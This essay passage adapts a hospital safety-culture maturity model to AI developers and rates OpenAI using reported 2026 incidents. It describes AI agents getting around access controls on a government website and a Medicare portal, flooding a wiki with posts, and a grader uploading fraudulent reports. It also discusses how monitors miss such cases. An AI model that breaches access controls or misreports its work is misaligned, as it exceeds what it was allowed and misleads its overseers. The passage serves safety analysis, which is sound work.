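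### Objections and replies

Self-rating weakens every result based on the model, and Randall and colleagues expected any errors to be mostly overestimates. A Canadian study, *Striving for high reliability in healthcare*, shows what leaders can miss. Rotteau, Goldman and colleagues (2022) interviewed 71 people at a children's hospital that had adopted the same network's methods in 2015. Nurses made up more than 80 percent of the safety coaches, while physicians described little or no follow-up after their first training. Executives valued a daily safety briefing that gave them a better view of the front line, but clinical representatives often had nothing to report, and one leader admitted that the briefing sometimes turned into a meeting about beds.

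People also understood the principles differently. Many took deference to expertise to mean following the chain of command, which is nearly the opposite of what Weick and Sutcliffe intended. One surgical physician, who took simplicity to be a virtue, said, "We definitely don't have a reluctance to simplify." A pharmacist often felt pressure to approve medicines whose printed labels were hard to read.

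Rotteau and colleagues did not use the model, so their findings do not prove that any hospital's rating was wrong. An honest assessment would pick up this unevenness, because the model rates physicians separately and requires improvement to reach every clinical area, but the executives in the briefing would be the ones completing the assessment.

Another objection is that the Joint Commission has a stake in its own model. The best reply is that outsiders have tested it. Randall and colleagues, for example, worked for a hospital system, a university and a children's hospital, and declared no financial interest. This reply is weaker for the 2016 and 2019 studies, which appeared in the Joint Commission's own journal. The Joint Commission could answer the objection more directly by comparing the more than 900 assessments hospitals have completed with those hospitals' records of harm. Even a fraction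 of the assessments would be a much larger sample than 25.

Chassin and Loeb's claim that hospitals must pass through the stages in order remains untested. Testing it would require rating the same hospitals every year or two and recording whether any skipped a stage, and whether those that did later slipped back. None of the studies above did this. The 2019 survey found weaker safety culture after major organizational changes, which suggests that hospitals can also move down the stages. If the order is only typical, the model can still help hospital leaders plan, but they have less reason to postpone a useful practice because it belongs to a later stage.

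A peer reviewer of the VA's 2019 review warned that a singular focus on zero harm might have unintended bad effects, and critics fear in particular that staff will hide errors to keep the number down. After the VA publicly committed to zero harm, however, its lead facilities reported more minor events, which is evidence against this fear for events of that kind. The four programs in the VA's review also provide slight evidence for the goal. The two that aimed for zero cut serious events by 83 and 100 percent, while the two that aimed for a cut of 75 to 80 percent achieved 55 and 67 percent. But there were only four programs, and they ran for different lengths of time, so they cannot show that the target caused the difference.

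Clinicians have a more basic complaint, that some patients will die whatever the hospital does. A physician in the Canadian study raised this about the word "failure". Chassin and Loeb's goal allows for such deaths because it covers only preventable harm. But someone has to decide which harm was preventable, and a hospital that decides this itself can get closer to zero by calling more harm unavoidable.

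## Rewriting the model for an AI developer

Raymond Arnold, who works on the web forum LessWrong, brought the hospital evidence into the debate about AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, Arnold (2022) asked, after about ten hours of reading, whether these companies could learn from aircraft carriers and hospitals. In March 2023 he argued that they should start changing their culture immediately. His main example was Genesis Health System in Iowa, which took about eight years to nearly eliminate serious safety events. A developer that started in March 2023 and took as long would finish in 2031, and some people Arnold knew expected human-level AI before then.

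Arnold was somewhat skeptical of the hospital figures, noting that a hospital could report fewer serious safety events by changing what it counts as the standard of care. *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system* (Cropper, Harb and colleagues, 2018) reported a steady drop in serious safety events over nine years, but four of its five authors worked at Genesis, and Genesis staff decided which events counted. The hospital's current web page, MercyOne's *Awards, Honors and Accreditations*, claims zero serious safety events in fiscal years 2017, 2019 and 2020. It leaves out 2018, so Genesis presumably had at least one that year.

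Arnold treated eight years as a rough lower bound on how long such a change takes. That is too high, because Nationwide Children's Hospital reported most of its improvement within two years. His argument still holds, since even two years is a long time for a company that releases several models a year. His more serious reservation is that AI researchers get much slower and vaguer feedback than hospital staff, who repeat roughly the same tasks and whose mistakes usually show quickly.

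Others made related arguments around the same time. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues listed organizational failures as one of the four main sources of catastrophic AI risk. David Manheim pointed out in a preprint on safety culture for AI that most safety cultures rely on routines such as checklists and drills, which suit present dangers better than rare or future ones.

### Four components rewritten

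Nobody appears to have published a version of Chassin and Loeb's model for AI developers, so the following one is only an illustration.

| Component | Beginning | Developing | Advancing | Approaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Attends to little beyond legal compliance | Full board only hears reports from its safety committee | Full board helps set safety goals, approves a plan, regularly reviews incidents and progress | Keeps up these reviews, commits to zero catastrophic harm from every model, and decides in advance what would make it stop work on one |
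| Senior capabilities researchers | Rarely lead safety work; few take part | Lead some safety projects; take part in some teams | Often lead safety projects; take part in most teams, with important gaps | Routinely lead safety projects, accept safety specialists as leaders, take part in every team |
| Safety as a strategic priority | Not a central aim | One of many competing priorities | Among the top three or four | The highest priority |
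| Identifying unsafe conditions | Company investigates only incidents that harmed someone and overlooks close calls | A few teams pilot close-call reporting and catch some problems early | Staff and automated monitors in many teams report hazards before they harm anyone | Staff and monitors routinely report close calls; managers fix the causes early and tell staff and affected outsiders |

In the original model, a hospital board could reach the top stage by passing a resolution. The version for AI developers adds a point about stopping work, taken from Kroll, Smart and colleagues' *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), an article on what AI developers could learn from disasters such as the Challenger explosion. They argue that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. The goal is also narrower than zero harm, because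 hospitals can judge whether an injury was preventable by comparing the care with an accepted standard, while AI developers have no such standard for most of the harm their models might do.

Senior capabilities researchers, who make models more powerful, take the place of physicians in the model. Both groups have high status and can easily find work elsewhere, and their daily decisions create or remove many of the hazards. Unlike a physician, who sees the injured patient, a researcher may never meet anyone a model has harmed. Arnold worried that the people best at designing AI may not be good at foreseeing how it could go wrong. For that reason, researchers' willingness to accept safety specialists as leaders probably matters more than physicians' willingness does in a hospital.

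The row on priorities needed the biggest change. Chassin and Loeb wrote about quality, and good care is what a hospital exists to provide. Dan Wolterman, who ran a group of twelve Houston hospitals, could therefore call patient safety "our only core value" without conflicting with the hospitals' business. At an AI developer, "quality" would mostly mean capability, so the row has to refer to safety instead, which can conflict directly with the next release. Arnold asked AI developers to put this kind of reliability among their top three priorities, which would place them at the advancing stage, one stage below what Chassin and Loeb expected of hospitals.

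### OpenAI's agents in 2026

The row on unsafe conditions is the easiest to try out, because OpenAI has published cases of misbehavior by its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The count had reached 19 by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one June case, an internal model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning. The automated grader that scored its work did not consistently flag the behavior and marked some responses correct.

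The best-documented case is a breach of a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On June 19, an agent researching medical spending hacked into the portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, 54 days later, after a review of billions of past runs. On September 10, at least 29 days after finding the breach, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency at an address meant for tips from the public, where staff noticed the message a day and a half later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots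 AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

On this evidence, "developing" is the most defensible rating for OpenAI. The company was not at the approaching stage in June, since that requires managers to fix problems early and tell the people affected. The advancing stage is also hard to defend, because it requires many teams to report hazards before they do harm, and a search two months later does not meet that requirement. But a company at the beginning stage would not have searched billions of runs for incidents that nobody had complained about.

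According to Forlini, OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all evaluation runs and all reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that it was also introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues. These steps could justify a rating of "advancing" if they work, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether they do.

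Outsiders can sometimes rule out a high rating in this way, but they can rarely confirm one. They can see dates, delays and written rules. For example, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers AI safety concerns and has a section against retaliation, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on responding to incidents and reporting them externally. Neither document shows whether staff use the policy to raise concerns or hear back when they do. Outsiders also do not know what the board did about the 19 cases.

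They also cannot know how many cases OpenAI found but did not publish. In September, outside researchers reported roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could reconstruct the episode because the wiki kept a public edit history. If an agent tampers with a company's internal systems, outsiders have no comparable public record to search.

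For the same reason, the 19 cases do not show that OpenAI is less safe than its competitors. A developer that has published no such cases may have looked less carefully. The VA's lead hospitals may likewise have reported more safety events because their staff were more willing to report them.

### Failures too rare to count

Robust process improvement (RPI) is the hardest domain to transfer, because it depends on failures frequent enough to count. In one Joint Commission project at ten hospitals, for example, the share of patient handoffs that lacked necessary information fell from 41 percent to 18 percent.

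Catastrophes differ from other failures because a clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose each deployment of a model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The probability of 100 deployments without one is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. For a developer whose models are ten times safer, it is about 99 percent, so the two developers are almost equally likely to have a clean record. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 clean deployments. This assumes the risk stays constant, but developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones.

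RPI could still help with a developer's routine failures. A company could count how often a team skips a required safety test, or how many days pass before someone investigates an alert, and then work on the main causes.

Developers could also count close calls instead of catastrophes. Chassin and Loeb describe a similar approach to wrong-site surgery, which is too rare for any one hospital to track. Five hospitals and three surgery centers counted the cases with any risk of a wrong-site operation. The share of cases with a risk fell from 39 to 21 percent at the scheduling stage and from 59 to 29 percent in the operating room. These hospitals had a good idea of which risks to count because wrong-site operations had happened before, but AI developers have no past catastrophe to learn from, so they have to guess which close calls matter.

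They also have to notice the close calls. Suppose a company's agents misbehave 20 times a year and its monitors catch half the cases. If the monitors catch only a quarter the next year, the count falls from ten to five and the company seems twice as safe. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of its technical documentation, warns that monitoring can miss issues and flag legitimate activity. Of the four June cases that OpenAI published in October, it learned of three only in August or September, so a count at the end of July would have left them out.

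Missed close calls may do more damage in AI training than in a hospital. An unnoticed close call in a hospital is mainly a lost chance to learn, but in training it can also strengthen the behavior behind it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, explains that a scoring program rewards cheating it fails to detect, which makes the same cheating more likely next time. Graders are also not always trustworthy. In OpenAI's most recent published case, from October 6, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

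A developer could estimate how much its monitors miss by staging misbehavior and measuring the share they catch, or by having people read a random sample of unflagged runs. Staged tests cover only the kinds of misbehavior someone has thought of, and people may miss the same things the monitors miss. Still, a count of close calls is much more informative with an estimated detection rate than without one.

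### Whether outside rules create the culture

Chassin and Loeb thought regulatory mandates were "unlikely to be effective." In their view, regulation had played only a modest role in making airlines and cars safer and better, and the main drive for change had to come from hospitals. Their own employer had required hospitals to create a safety culture, which had mostly led to surveys. They wanted regulators to remove rules that get in the way and to support public reporting of reliable quality measures.

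A commenter on Arnold's 2023 post took nearly the opposite view, that probably only external force creates such cultures. The commenter predicted that most companies with highly developed risk management would turn out to be subject to government regulations. The organizations in the first reliability studies fit this prediction, since the Navy and the air traffic control system belonged to the government and a nuclear plant needs a license to operate. But regulation, even if necessary, is not sufficient, because ordinary hospitals also work under many rules and Chassin and Loeb found them far from reliable.

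Competition might also push companies to improve. Chassin and Loeb credit it with much of the improvement in other American industries, for example when Japanese carmakers put pressure on their US rivals. Among AI developers, it may weaken safety instead. Kroll and colleagues describe a permanent rush in which companies sacrifice safety margins for fear of falling behind. This difference makes sense, because drivers notice when a car keeps breaking down, but customers cannot notice a model's small risk of catastrophe.

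At OpenAI, publicity seems to have had more effect in 2026 than law or competition. The company set up its disclosures page after a July hack of the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents, and it promised a disclosure framework the day after the researchers published their report on the wiki. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to Australian parliamentarians and described new internal measures, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. These responses support Chassin and Loeb's preference for public reporting but count against their hope that organizations will change without outside pressure.

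Existing rules don't cover these incidents well. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that an agent-filled wiki was neither. Australia now plans a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to notify the government of cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", or for refusing independent checks of their models. A notification duty could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach and its email, but not the 54 days before that record. A company penalized only for failing to report incidents it knows about also has less reason to look for others. The independent checks are therefore the more valuable part of the plan.

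### Other industries, and the limits of copying

Hospitals may also be the wrong comparison. Arnold suspected that designing new aircraft was closer to AI research than flying them from a carrier, though he did not know where to find research on aircraft design. Another commenter on his 2023 post suggested comparing AI developers to the makers of computer chips and self-driving cars, who build new products in stages when a failure could ruin the company. Their verification teams, which look for as many important bugs as possible, are often larger than their design teams. Self-driving car companies start in limited areas and weather, and widen those limits only as evidence accumulates.

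This comparison fits AI developers better in some ways. It covers decisions about releasing a new product, which the hospital model hardly addresses, and chip makers give real resources to the people who look for faults. But chip engineers can test a chip against a precise specification, and nobody can write a complete specification for a general-purpose model. Kroll and colleagues mention a division error in an Intel chip that complete testing would have revealed. They add that a whole system can fail even when all its components meet their specifications. A developer could reasonably model its release decisions on chip makers' practice and its reporting of close calls on hospitals'.

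Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, also warn anyone who borrows from either industry that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system that a company can install. They recommend many of the practices of high-reliability organizations, but say that adding them one at a time does not have predictable effects. For instance, experiments on teams have found that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect if the others see the dissent as a formality.

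Silicon Valley Bank is their example of a safeguard that failed in this way. Its risk department ran a stress test, found that rising interest rates could hurt the bank's bond portfolio, and then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, which set off a run, and it collapsed. The bank would probably have received credit under a maturity model for having a risk department and running the test. To avoid this mistake, a rating team at an AI developer would have to ask what happened after the last few unwelcome findings.

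Current outside ratings of AI developers are far from this. They rely heavily on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they will manage serious risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these frameworks differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they call for tests, and what developers commit to doing about the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they have a strong risk culture, and it gave one company 75 percent because its framework mentions embedding "risk-aware practices" in daily work. That is weaker evidence than a hospital's self-rating, in which leaders at least have to answer questions about what they do. An anonymous survey asking a developer's staff whether they had heard back about the last hazard they reported would be much better evidence, but outsiders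 can use one only if the developer agrees to run it and publish the answers.
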